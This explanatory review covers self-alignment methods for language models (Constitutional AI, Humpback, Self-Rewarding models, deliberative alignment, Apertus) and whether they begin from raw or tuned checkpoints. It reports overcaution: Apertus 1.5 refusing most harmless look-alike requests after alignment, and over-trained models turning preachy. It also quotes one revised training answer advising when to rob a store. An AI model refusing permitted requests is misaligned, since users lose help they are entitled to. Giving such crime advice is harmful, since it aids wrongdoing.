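# Do self-alignment methods start from raw pretrained models? The role of instruction-tuned checkpoints and seed data

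## What self-alignment is, and where earlier tuning can enter it

Self-alignment trains a language model mostly on material the model produces itself. The model writes responses to requests, criticises them or picks the better of two, and then learns from the result. People write a short list of rules or values, called principles or a constitution, but provide few labels. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) describes self-alignment as reducing the need for human labels "by letting a model supervise itself". Self-alignment is attractive partly because it is cheaper. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that a human preference judgment costs about a dollar or more, and one from a strong AI model less than a cent.

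Few pipelines start from scratch, however. Many start from a model already tuned to be helpful, from human-written conversations, or from the output of earlier aligned models. Here, "seed" means any such starting material. Researchers disagree about whether a pipeline needs a seed and what it gets from one, and the disagreement is harder to settle because they use the same words for quite different starting points.

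### From base model to assistant

A base model, also called a raw or pretrained model, has learned only to predict text. Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token given those before it. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, write this as

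$$P_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

The formula does not distinguish a question from any other text. In one of Lambert's examples, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" continues the pattern with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy instead of answering. Lambert also gives Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. It correctly names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant, also names Bush, but it responds in the form of an answer, giving the dates of his two terms and then stopping. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows the same contrast between the base and instruct versions of Ministral 3 3B, a newer and much smaller model.

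Four methods do most of the work of turning the one into the other.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on example responses. Usually only the response counts towards the loss, so the model learns to answer requests rather than write them. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, needed roughly 10,000 examples for this step, according to Lambert. A saved copy of the resulting model's weights is called an instruction-tuned checkpoint.

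Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing pairs of responses. A second model, the preference model or reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from a frozen reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

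Here $\pi$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model (normally the checkpoint this stage started from), and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same process, but an AI model makes the comparisons. The model receives a principle and two responses, and picks the response that fits the principle better. Prompting a model to score or compare responses is called LLM-as-a-judge.

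Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. It trains directly on pairs of a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, and lowers the loss

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability, relative to the reference model, faster than the rejected one does.

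The starting model has a lasting effect when it serves as the reference model. Lambert derives the exact solution of the RLHF objective, which DPO also targets, and it is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. A response's probability under the starting model is therefore a factor in its final probability. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a response that the starting model makes a hundred times rarer than its rival needs a reward advantage of about 0.46 to become equally likely. If a checkpoint already answers requests, its higher probabilities for those answers still favor them after training.

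The question of whether such methods add abilities to a model or bring out ones it already has is an older one. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says that training InstructGPT was a way to "unlock" abilities its base model, GPT-3, already had, because the procedure used less than 2 percent of the compute and data used in pretraining. Lambert holds a similar view, but only for recipes with little training after pretraining, since some developers now use far more compute in these later stages.

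### What "starts from a base model" can mean

In the strict sense, a base model has had no post-training, the collective name for the methods above. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers evaluate base models for reasoning, uses the term this way. It counts even midtraining, a late stage of training on a smaller, more selective body of text, as pretraining.

Other researchers call whatever model their experiment starts from "base". *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline in which one model designs and checks its own training tasks, scores the responses and learns from the scores. The paper names Qwen 3.6-27B as its base model, but it also assumes a post-trained model that can already reason. Both statements are true if "base" means the model before the new training was added, but a reader who takes it to mean a raw pretrained model will credit the method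 with far more than it did.

Even a base model that is raw in the strict sense may have been trained on instruction data and other models' output. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the 100 billion tokens used in midtraining its base model. About 6 percent is instruction data, with 5.0 percent from Flan, a collection of language tasks written as instructions, and 1.1 percent from the SFT examples of Tülu 3. Another 8 percent or so is thinking traces, which are worked reasoning written by other models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini. The developers included both kinds of data to prepare the model for post-training. Lambert notes that the Tülu 3 examples came largely from models such as GPT-4o, so the Olmo 3 base model has been trained on many answers from aligned assistants before any self-alignment begins. The Olmo team publishes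 its data mix, but for recent base models such as Llama or Mistral, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that training on other models' output cannot be ruled out. It treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean case.

Training data of this kind changes how a base model behaves. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of the base model Olmo-3-7B's response as a full stop with a paragraph break, then "Okay". Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 42 to 78 percent, against 75 percent for a version trained with reinforcement learning. "Okay" opens 83 percent of the synthetic reasoning traces in the midtraining data. To test whether the data caused the effect, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller midtraining mix and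 retrained the model on it. Accuracy after the opening "Chicken" rose from 2.4 to 37.2 percent. A case study on safety found that some openings led to refusals and others to compliance, in line with different types of training document. Most of this work concerns mathematics, and it does not make a base model aligned. But a model described as raw can evidently already have some of an assistant's habits, which a two-token opening can bring out.

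### Six places where earlier tuning can enter

The most obvious route for earlier tuning is the initial weights, and a label such as "base" or "instruct" gives at least some indication of whether they were already tuned. The other five routes are easier to miss.

One model can write the training responses and another can learn from them. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned a pretrained model on responses written and revised by a helpful-only model, one trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. The pretrained model's weights were raw at the start, but the helpful-only model's earlier tuning could still influence it through those responses. SFT trains a model to copy its examples token by token, so this route carries more from one model to the next than any other.

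A model that critiques or judges passes on its preferences and, when its critiques shape a revision, some of its wording. This model can be the learner itself, as in SIGMA, or an outside model. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (2025) criticizes an earlier method, SPPO, for getting its preference labels from external reward models and its prompts from existing datasets.

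Prompts determine which requests the learner is trained to handle, even though it is normally not trained to reproduce them. If a chat model writes the prompts and refuses to write dangerous ones, the learner gets no training in refusing dangerous requests.

Human-written examples can serve as SFT data or as in-context exemplars, which are worked examples in the prompt that the model imitates without any change to its weights. A few examples can be used to generate a very large dataset, so their number is a poor measure of their influence, even if it fairly reflects the human labour involved. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Self-Instruct, which used 175 seed tasks to prompt a pretrained model to generate more than 52,000 instructions.

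The last place earlier tuning can enter is the choice of checkpoint. A training run produces many saved versions of the model, and teams often do several runs with different settings, then keep the version that scores best on a held-out evaluation. If a chat model grades that evaluation, its preferences help select the final model, even though no training step used them.

### One pipeline, traced through all six

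Suppose a public library wants to build an assistant. It starts with a base model in the strict sense. An existing chat model writes 10,000 questions that visitors might ask. The base model answers each question twice, using a prompt that contains ten principles and three exemplars, all written by the librarians. The same base model then judges the two answers. So that this doesn't require instruction following, the pipeline formats them as a multiple-choice item ending in "The better answer is" and checks whether "A" or "B" has the higher probability. The library fine-tunes the base model on the 10,000 winning answers, without the principles and exemplars in the prompt, and saves ten checkpoints during training. A second chat model compares sample answers from all ten, and the library keeps the checkpoint that this model ranks highest.

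| Place of entry | What the library uses | Does earlier assistant tuning enter? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Base model | No, unless through midtraining |
| Writer of the responses | The same base model | No, with the same proviso |
| Critic or judge | The same base model | No, with the same proviso |
| Source of the prompts | A chat model | Yes |
| Human-written examples | Three exemplars by the librarians | No, but human supervision does |
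| Choice of checkpoint | A second chat model | Yes |

The librarians announce that they have aligned an assistant from scratch. This is true if they mean that nobody had already tuned the weights as an assistant. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, use the phrase to mean without relying on existing well-aligned models. The library doesn't meet that standard, because both its prompts and its checkpoint depend on such models. The claim is also false if "from scratch" means without human guidance, since the librarians wrote exemplars and principles, or if it has its usual machine-learning meaning of training from random weights, which the library did not do.

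These dependencies differ in how much information they can convey. Picking one checkpoint out of ten conveys at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If the second chat model had instead judged the 10,000 pairs of answers, it could have conveyed up to 10,000 bits. A few bits can still decide the outcome, for instance when a run starts to go wrong halfway through and the judge picks a checkpoint from before that point. The influence of the prompts is harder to quantify, because they contain a lot of text but the learner doesn't imitate any of it directly.

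The library example is invented but realistic. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) started with raw Llama 2 weights, but took new prompts from a chat model and used another, Claude 2, to decide when to stop training. SIGMA is nearly the reverse, since it starts with tuned weights but then gets all its prompts, responses and rewards from the model itself. Knowing which method started from a "base" model doesn't settle which one better deserves to be called self-alignment.

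### What a seed might supply

A seed could contribute any of three capabilities. Instruction following means recognizing a request and carrying it out. Critique and judgment means telling which of two responses better meets a standard and identifying what is wrong with the worse one. Knowledge of norms means knowing what people consider honest, harmful or fair. Without it, a principle such as "be ethical" would mean nothing to the model.

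A model can have one of these and lack another. A base model may complete "Reading a friend's diary without asking is" with "a breach of trust" but answer the question "May I read my friend's diary?" with five more questions, because it has learned the norm but not how to follow instructions. An assistant may write a good summary on request but always pick the first one when choosing between two. A judge model may reliably find the more accurate of two answers about picking locks but ignore whose lock it is.

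A model can also have learned a norm without following it. Bai and colleagues' helpful-only model recommended an app for getting into a neighbour's wifi, then called this an invasion of privacy when prompted for a critique. Bad behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned the relevant norms, and a seed that corrects the behaviour may not have taught the model any.

There are three views of where self-alignment should start, each based on a different guess about which capabilities a raw model lacks. The first is that a model must be a competent assistant before it can usefully correct itself, so the pipeline should start from a helpful model. The second is that the pipeline can start from a raw model if it adds a small set of human-written examples, enough to show the model what answering and judging look like. The third and most ambitious is that the raw model already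 has what alignment requires, and that principles and a well-built prompt can draw it out.

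## The case for starting from a helpful model

A written principle such as "Rewrite the answer so that it no longer helps anyone break the law" improves an answer only if the model treats it as an instruction and carries it out. Base models often fail to do this, so developers first train an assistant that follows instructions, using as many human labels as that takes, and then use written principles to correct its behavior.

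Anthropic's Constitutional AI paper, published in December 2022, founded this approach. It is now dated. Its largest models had 52 billion parameters, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their 16 principles in a fairly ad hoc way, for research. But other developers have copied the pipeline's structure many times, and a short summary of it easily obscures which model was trained on what.

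### Which model does what

The pipeline begins with a pretrained language model and a helpful-only model. Bai and colleagues made the helpful-only model by applying RLHF to a pretrained model, using human comparisons of helpfulness and no labels about harm.

The supervised stage uses red-team prompts, which invite bad answers. People wrote 42,496 of them while trying to bait a model into harmful replies, and a pretrained model, given a few examples, wrote another 140,335, bringing the total to 182,831. The helpful model answers each prompt, then is instructed to criticize its answer and rewrite it, with both instructions drawn at random from the constitution. Each prompt goes through four rounds of critique and revision, each starting from the latest version, which yields about 731,000 revisions. The helpful model sometimes wrote a critique where a revision belonged, so the researchers added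 worked examples of both to the prompt.

To keep the trained model useful, they also took 135,296 ordinary requests written by people and sampled two answers to each from the helpful model. Then they fine-tuned a pretrained model, not the helpful one, on these answers and the revisions. The resulting model, SL-CAI, learned from about a million responses, all written by the helpful model.

In the reinforcement learning stage, SL-CAI writes two responses to each red-team prompt, and a judge picks the less harmful one according to a principle. In the plain version, the judge is a pretrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt. Its probabilities for "A" and "B" become the training labels, so if it gives A a probability of 70 percent, the label for A is 0.7 rather than 1. In the other version, the judge reasons in writing before it chooses. Bai and colleagues used the helpful model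 for this because it usually wrote better reasoning. The reasoning also made the judge almost certain of every choice, so they had to limit its probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent to keep the final model from giving extreme responses.

A preference model then learns from the 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people supplied about 43 percent of its training data. Reinforcement learning starts from SL-CAI and uses this preference model as its reward.

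Crowdworkers found the final models almost never evasive and more harmless than models trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harm. But with too much training, the models became preachy and told people who had asked offensive questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

In the supervised stage, the helpful model revises its own answers, and a raw pretrained model is then finetuned on the revisions. The abstract makes this hard to see, because Bai and colleagues write that they sample from "an initial model" and then "finetune the original model", which sounds like a single model correcting itself. In this stage, at least, the abstract's "self-improvement" is closer to one model teaching another.

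### Why start there

Bai and colleagues write that their method "bootstraps" the helpful model's ability to follow instructions. Developers have already collected human helpfulness labels to train that ability, and the second stage reuses it. This saves the most labeling work when the goals change, because a developer can rewrite a page of principles and run the pipeline again instead of hiring people to compare thousands of new answers.

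Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024), an open reproduction, shows how easy such a change is. The team altered two pairs of critique and revision instructions to ask for sarcasm and humor, and obtained a dataset of snarky refusals. But revision did not always remove the chat model's tendency to help. One revised answer in the dataset mocks a user who asked when to rob a convenience store, and then recommends the night, "when there's less people around".

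The second reason is that reinforcement learning can reward only the answers a model happens to produce. Suppose a raw model gives a harmless and engaged answer to a red-team prompt once in 500 tries, on average. If supervised training first raises the rate to one in five, reinforcement learning has a hundred times as many good answers to reinforce from the same number of samples. Bai and colleagues say the main purpose of their supervised stage was to shift the model's responses so that the reinforcement learning stage needed less exploration and less time. They also expected using more principles to help with exploration. Adding principles made the revisions more varied, though not more harmless.

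This argument is weaker than it looks. Bai and colleagues trained the RLHF models in the same paper, including the helpful-only model, by reinforcement learning directly from pretrained weights, without a supervised stage. In earlier work the group had first applied context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one, but they dropped this step because it added little compared with the gains from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning evidently worked from a raw model, at least when the reward came from human labels. Exploration is therefore a good reason to expect a head start to save computing time, but not to expect a raw model to fail without one.

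A model trained only to be helpful is also preferable because it doesn't habitually evade sensitive questions. Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm, often met such questions with replies like "I can't answer that", because crowdworkers had rewarded evasion. A helpful-only model answers the question, often badly, which leaves a substantive answer to critique and revise. Bai and colleagues report that the revised answers were rarely evasive. Hugging Face's requirements likewise include a chat model that follows instructions, "preferably with no alignment baked in".

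The best argument may come from a later paper, *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which contends that instruction-tuned models are better at noticing when their answers violate a principle than at avoiding the violation. If that is right, critique and revision can use this gap to produce better training data. A raw model may have the same gap, but it is harder to exploit without instruction following.

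Bai and colleagues, who introduced the helpful start, did not think it was necessary. They expected that a pretrained model with "extensive prompting" could achieve helpfulness and instruction following without human feedback, but left this for future work. They added that their ultimate goal was to make human supervision more efficient and better targeted, not to remove it entirely. Their experiments showed that a helpful start is enough, but not that it is needed, since they never ran the supervised stage with a raw model writing the revisions.

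### Does self-critique need an RLHF warm-up?

In 2023, Sun and colleagues wrote that Constitutional AI's self-critique "necessitates RLHF warm-up", unlike their own method, which starts from a raw model.

This is accurate for the supervised stage, where an RLHF model wrote the answers, critiques and revisions, but it overstates what the method requires. The plain preference labels came from a pretrained model without instruction tuning. For the supervised stage, Bai and colleagues say they need a model trained to follow instructions, and RLHF is only one way to train one. Their RLHF model also could not reliably keep critiques and revisions apart until they gave it worked examples. Some of its success must therefore be due to those examples, which a raw model can also imitate.

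In another respect the objection is too mild. The term "warm-up" suggests that human labels are needed only at the start, but Constitutional AI also uses human helpfulness labels later, to train the preference model. A developer who replaced the helpful model with a well-prompted raw one would still be using 135,296 human comparisons. Sun and colleagues' stronger point is therefore about the total amount of human supervision, and their case would have been better if they had not tied it to self-critique.

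Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct test in *AUTOALIGN*, a software toolkit that reproduces several alignment methods. They present their version of Constitutional AI as a way to align base models, with worked examples in the prompt at each step. Their starting model, Mistral v0.1, scored 0.54 on SALAD-Bench, a safety test. Its score rose to 0.75 after supervised training on its own revisions, and to 0.86 after DPO on its own judgments. Mistral v0.2 rose from 0.81 to 0.92.

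If those starting models were raw, the warm-up is unnecessary, but Lu and colleagues use "base" loosely. They call another model, Qwen2-7B-Base, a "base instruction-following model" and note that its developers included instructions in the last part of its pretraining. Lu and colleagues also mixed in 2.5 parts of helpful data for every part of revisions. Their result makes it plausible that worked examples can replace RLHF in the critique and revision steps, but it doesn't show that the finished assistant could do without another source of helpfulness.

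### How far later methods kept the helpful start

Most later pipelines that train on principles still used a tuned model to write the training data. The bigger change was in the model being trained, which in Constitutional AI had been a raw pretrained model.

The early open reproductions kept the original split between the model that generates the data and the model trained on it. At Hugging Face, Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote, criticized and revised the answers, and the team then fine-tuned the raw Mistral-7B, as the model card for *mistral-7b-sft-constitutional-ai* confirms. They also added UltraChat, a set of conversations that Lu and colleagues classify as distillation from a teacher model. Their DPO stage used no judge and treated each revision as the preferred response and the original answer as the rejected one. NVIDIA's tutorial on Constitutional AI uses the same two Mistral models in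 the same roles, but adds a larger one, Mixtral-8x7B, as the judge and blends in human preferences for helpfulness.

Hugging Face's team added a modest share of constitutional data to make their model safer, but its score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, also rose from about 6.25 to 6.38. The team explained this unintended gain by saying that Mistral-7B-Instruct is a strong model and that their own had "inherited some of the helpfulness" through the data. The safety gain was clearer, though the test had only ten red-team prompts. The trained model avoided undesirable content on all ten, and a baseline did so on five.

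Other developers fine-tuned an instruction-tuned model instead of a raw pretrained one. *Contextual Constitutional AI*, a small experiment on choosing principles to suit the request, uses Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 as its "helpful-only model" and fine-tunes that same model. This is more literally "self-alignment" than Bai and colleagues' version, since the model that revises is also the one that is trained, but someone else had already trained that model to be an assistant.

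The most prominent case is OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), a method the company used for its o-series reasoning models. OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then put the relevant safety policy in the model's prompt and had it reason about the policy before answering. A reward model with access to the policy filtered the responses. OpenAI fine-tuned the model on the remaining responses with the policy removed from the prompts, so that it learned to recall the rules and reason about them unaided. This is context distillation that includes the reasoning. OpenAI then applied reinforcement learning with the same reward model. The method needs no human-written safety answers, but it depends on a model that can read a policy, apply it to a case and explain its reasoning. OpenAI's diagram labels that model "G_base", another use of "base" for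 a model trained well beyond pretraining.

OpenAI used the same starting point for GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a "base reasoning model" that is given the policy and writes the training answers. Other projects again use different models as teacher and student. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) uses a stronger reasoning model to teach a weaker one, and cites several other projects where the two differ. Larger teachers gave safer answers on its training prompts. This fits the view that the second stage is only as good as the assistant it relies on, but copying a stronger model is hardly self-alignment.

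The Swiss AI Initiative's open models, whose pipeline is publicly documented, followed the same order. According to *Apertus* (2025), the developers first used SFT to teach the models to follow instructions and only then aligned them. For controversial topics, they wrote the Swiss AI Charter, 11 articles based on Swiss constitutional values, and surveyed 163 residents, who agreed with the articles almost unanimously. An outside model, Qwen3-32B, was given the whole charter and rated each response from 1 to 9. The responses came from Apertus after SFT and from other models. For ordinary topics, the scores came from an existing reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs.

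Scores for the successor, Apertus 1.5, give a rough view of what each stage contributed. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) reports the developers' own measure of agreement with the charter, a length-adjusted win rate. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 33 percent after SFT, 34 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and 57 after DPO. A last stage, in which the judge's prompt contains the full charter (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026), raised the score to 67. The released 70-billion-parameter model scored 72. In the smaller model, then, training in instruction following and reasoning did not by itself produce a high score, which supports having a separate stage for values. But every score comes from a model that had already been through SFT, so the results don't show how a raw model would have responded to the later stages.

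Reflect relies most on the helpful starting model, because it involves no training. The model answers with the principles in its prompt and rates its answer from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any rating is below 3, it criticizes and rewrites the answer. Each step gives the model an instruction, sometimes with strict format rules, and Bell and colleagues say the method is for an instruction-tuned model. They also show that the revised answers can serve as training data, which is similar to Bai and colleagues' supervised stage.

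| Pipeline | Main writer of the responses | Weights at the start | Judge or reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Helpful-only model, later SL-CAI | Pretrained | Pretrained or helpful model for harm, people for helpfulness |
| Hugging Face | Mistral-7B-Instruct, plus UltraChat | Pretrained | None; the revision counts as better |
| NVIDIA's tutorial | Mistral-7B-Instruct, later the learner | Pretrained | Mixtral-8x7B for harm, people for helpfulness |
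| OpenAI | Helpful reasoning model | The same helpful model | Reward model with the safety policy |
| *Apertus* | Other models and Apertus after SFT | Apertus after SFT | Qwen3-32B for the charter, a reward model for the rest |
| Bell and colleagues | Instruction-tuned model | No training required | The same model |

Many projects start from a helpful model, but that is poor evidence that they need to. A company that sells an assistant has to train a helpful model anyway, and a researcher with a small budget can download one for free. For either of them, starting from a raw model would mean extra work to answer a question outside the project's scope. The survey does show that starting from a helpful model has worked with very different models and rules, from chat models with ten or so principles to reasoning models with detailed safety policies.

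### What the second stage does to the first

If a model is trained to be helpful first, later training can make it less helpful. To guard against this, Bai and colleagues mixed ordinary answers into the supervised data and human comparisons into the preference data. Hugging Face used all of UltraChat for the same purpose.

The precautions don't always work. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the Constitutional AI procedure with Llama 3-8B and cut the success rate of attacks by 40.8 percent, but helpfulness fell by 9.8 percent. The final model also showed clear signs of collapse, in which a model gets worse after training on its own flawed output. Zhang suspects that smaller models write too poorly to learn from their own output. That would support starting from a competent model, although noise in the training data could also cause collapse in a model of any size.

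Apertus 1.5 had a more severe problem. On a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the 8-billion-parameter model refused 3.6 percent after SFT and 81.5 percent after alignment. For the larger model, refusals rose from 2.9 to 67.6 percent. Most of the increase came during DPO, the stage that raised the smaller model's charter score the most. The charter's first article calls for clear, accurate and useful responses, and a model that refuses four in five of these requests does not provide them. A two-stage pipeline can evidently improve a model's score on the principles while undoing much of the helpfulness the first stage was meant to teach.

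Better rewards can limit the damage. For GPT-5, OpenAI scores each answer to a safety-related prompt for safety, $s$, and for helpfulness, $h$, both between 0 and 1, and uses the product as the reward:

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

A flat refusal with $s = 1$ and $h = 0.1$ earns only 0.1, while a careful partial answer with $s = 0.9$ and $h = 0.7$ earns 0.63. In controlled comparisons with a model trained to refuse, this approach raised the helpfulness of safe answers to malicious requests by more than one point on a four-point scale, with similar safety. The second stage then has to keep rewarding the quality that the first stage taught, which makes the two stages less distinct.

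### Must the principles come second?

Recent work suggests that values and skills can develop together, at least late in training, rather than one after the other. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI mixed a small amount of data for training traits such as honesty and openness to correction into a much larger body of standard reinforcement learning data. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than one trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computing but without the trait data. That data consisted of realistic conversations with users, however, so the experiment still required a model that could hold a conversation.

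Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, depart further from the two-stage plan. They train small add-on sets of weights, called adapters, on synthetic text that reflects a constitution and contains no harmful requests. An adapter trained on a base model can be attached to the post-trained version of that model without further training, and it makes the assistant harder to talk out of its rules. The principles can therefore be trained in without starting from an assistant. However, the finished system still gets its ability to follow instructions from ordinary post-training, and some model has to write the synthetic text first.

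## The case for a small set of human-written examples

Constitutional AI used well over 100,000 human comparisons to train its preference model to judge helpfulness. Other researchers think a few thousand good human-written answers to requests are enough. They fine-tune a raw model on these examples until it can answer requests in general. Since "grade this answer" is also a request, the same model can then grade answers. From that point on, it produces and filters its own training data with no further human work, however long training continues.

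This works only if the pretrained model already has most of the knowledge a good answer needs, because 3,000 examples are far too few to teach it medicine or tax law. Its grades must also be good enough that each round of training improves on the last, or the loop will train the model on its own mistakes. Researchers at Meta tested the idea in 2023 and, with colleagues at New York University, again in 2024. Both teams used 3,200 examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked the replies. They took only the opening exchanges of English conversations, and only those with the top-ranked reply.

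### Guessing the request from the answer

The web contains many good answers to questions that nobody wrote down. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to supply the questions. They fine-tuned raw LLaMA weights on the 3,200 pairs in both directions, producing a backward model that predicts the request from the reply and a forward model that replies to a request. The backward model then generated a request that each of 502,133 web passages might answer. For a passage on Asscher, baguette and emerald cuts, for example, it generated "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era."

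Many of the guesses and much of the text were poor, so the forward model graded every pair out of 5. Li and colleagues trained a new model on the seed and the best pairs, had it grade all the candidates again, and trained the final model on the seed and the new selection. Only 41,821 pairs, about 8 percent, scored at least 4.5, the strictest threshold, while 195,043 scored at least 4.

They named the resulting model Humpback. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the 65-billion-parameter version beat text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 83.7 percent of the time. Guanaco, a model of the same size trained on 9,000 Open Assistant examples, scored 71.8 percent. A Humpback built on Llama 2 70B scored 87.9 percent, while Llama 2-Chat, which Meta trained on about 1.4 million annotated examples, scored 92.7 percent.

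In Li and colleagues' ablations, training on more unfiltered web pairs alone either did not improve the model or made it worse. Filtered web pairs alone did help, increasingly so as their number grew, but they were no better than a similar amount of seed data. The large gains came from combining the seed data with the filtered pairs. Li and colleagues suggest that the seed data has the style of an assistant's replies, while the web text adds variety.

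The runs "without seed data" omit the seed data only from the final training set. Both the model that predicted the requests and the model that graded the pairs were still trained on the 3,200 seed examples. The ablation therefore shows that filtered web text is useful by itself, but not that the pipeline could run without seed data.

The grader was also weak. One of the researchers labelled 250 pairs by hand and judged 20 percent of them good, so random selection would be right 20 percent of the time. The first grader was right about 44 percent of the pairs it selected, but it found only 9 percent of the good ones. After one round of training these figures rose to 52 and 44 percent, compared with 88 and 92 percent for GPT-4. Even a grader this weak turned useless data into useful data, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to start with a small seed. The evidence that better grading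 produces a better model is weaker. Models trained on 100 pairs won 35.7 percent of comparisons when the first grader chose the pairs, 37.7 percent when the grader after one round of training chose them, and 41.0 percent when GPT-4 did, but each figure has a standard error of about 3 points.

Humpback is an unusual example of self-alignment because the model writes the requests and assigns the grades, while people wrote nearly all the answers it learns to imitate. The seed is small when measured by annotations, but the final training set contains about 45,000 human-written answers, most of them by people who did not know they were helping to train an assistant.

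### Grading its own answers

Yuan and colleagues replaced the web text with the model's own answers. Their method, Self-Rewarding Language Models, trains a series of models, starting from M0, the raw Llama 2 70B.

M1 is M0 after SFT on the 3,200 examples and 1,630 evaluation examples. Open Assistant has human rankings of competing replies but no scores or reasons, so the researchers had to make the evaluation examples. They trained a model on only the 3,200 examples and had it write a short justification and a score out of 5 for each reply. They kept the evaluations whose scores put the replies in the same order as the human rankings, and dropped some of the many that gave a 4. The model wrote these examples, but the researchers used human rankings to select them. Yuan and colleagues don't consider the evaluation examples strictly necessary, though the loop worked much less well without them.

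An answer can earn up to five points under the judging prompt, one at a time. It earns the first for being relevant, the second for covering much of the question, and the third for answering the basics in a useful way. For the fourth, it must be "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective" and well organized, and for the fifth, it must show expert knowledge and contain nothing superfluous. The prompt is in effect a short constitution that covers only helpfulness.

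The prompt itself is a considerable human contribution. With this prompt, a model trained only on the 3,200 examples ranked pairs of replies in the same order as humans 65.1 percent of the time. The same model agreed with humans 26.6 percent of the time with the prompt that Li and colleagues had used to filter web text, which describes five levels of quality for the model to choose from. Someone had to try both prompts and check the results against human rankings, and a count of training examples does not include that work.

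M1 then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades became a preferred and rejected pair, unless they tied. Training M1 with DPO on 3,964 such pairs produced M2, which repeated the process to create the 6,942 pairs used to train M3.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, M1 won 9.94 percent of comparisons, M2 15.38 percent and M3 20.44 percent. Llama 2-Chat 70B, built on the same raw model with far more human data, won 13.87 percent. The model also became a slightly better judge from M1 to M3, as its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7 percent to 81.7 percent, although it had received no new evaluation examples.

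Some of the gain may be due to length. The average answer grew from 1,092 characters for M1 to 2,552 for M3, and judges tend to prefer longer answers, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. The later models also did better in their own blind comparison of answers to 50 requests. But they ran only three iterations with one model and did not evaluate safety. Mathematics and reasoning improved little, so they infer that the loop mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. That fits the idea behind a small seed, but it also suggests a limit to what the loop can add.

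In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues left out rejected answers and fine-tuned only on 11,254 answers to which the model had given the top score. The resulting model was no better than the one trained on the seed data alone. Li and colleagues had improved their model with much the same procedure, but using answers written by people. A likely explanation is that a model learns little from its own best answers because it can already produce them. If so, a loop without outside text needs both good and bad answers, and a judge that can tell them apart.

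### The less visible inputs

Besides the human-written seed, the method relied on two outside models. Llama 2-Chat 70B wrote each new prompt from eight examples, six from the seed and two generated by a model. The human labels used to train Llama 2-Chat therefore had some influence on which requests the new model was trained on. Claude 2 was used to decide when to stop training. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 200 steps during DPO and used Claude 2 to compare each checkpoint's answers to 253 validation prompts with those of the previous checkpoint.

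Yuan and colleagues answer the first point in an appendix, where they write that they prepared the prompts in advance to save time and that the trained models could have written them. To check this, they gave 30 sets of examples to each of M1, M2 and M3 and read the results. Every model produced new requests in all 30 cases, but M2 and M3 tended to answer them too, so a developer would have to trim the output.

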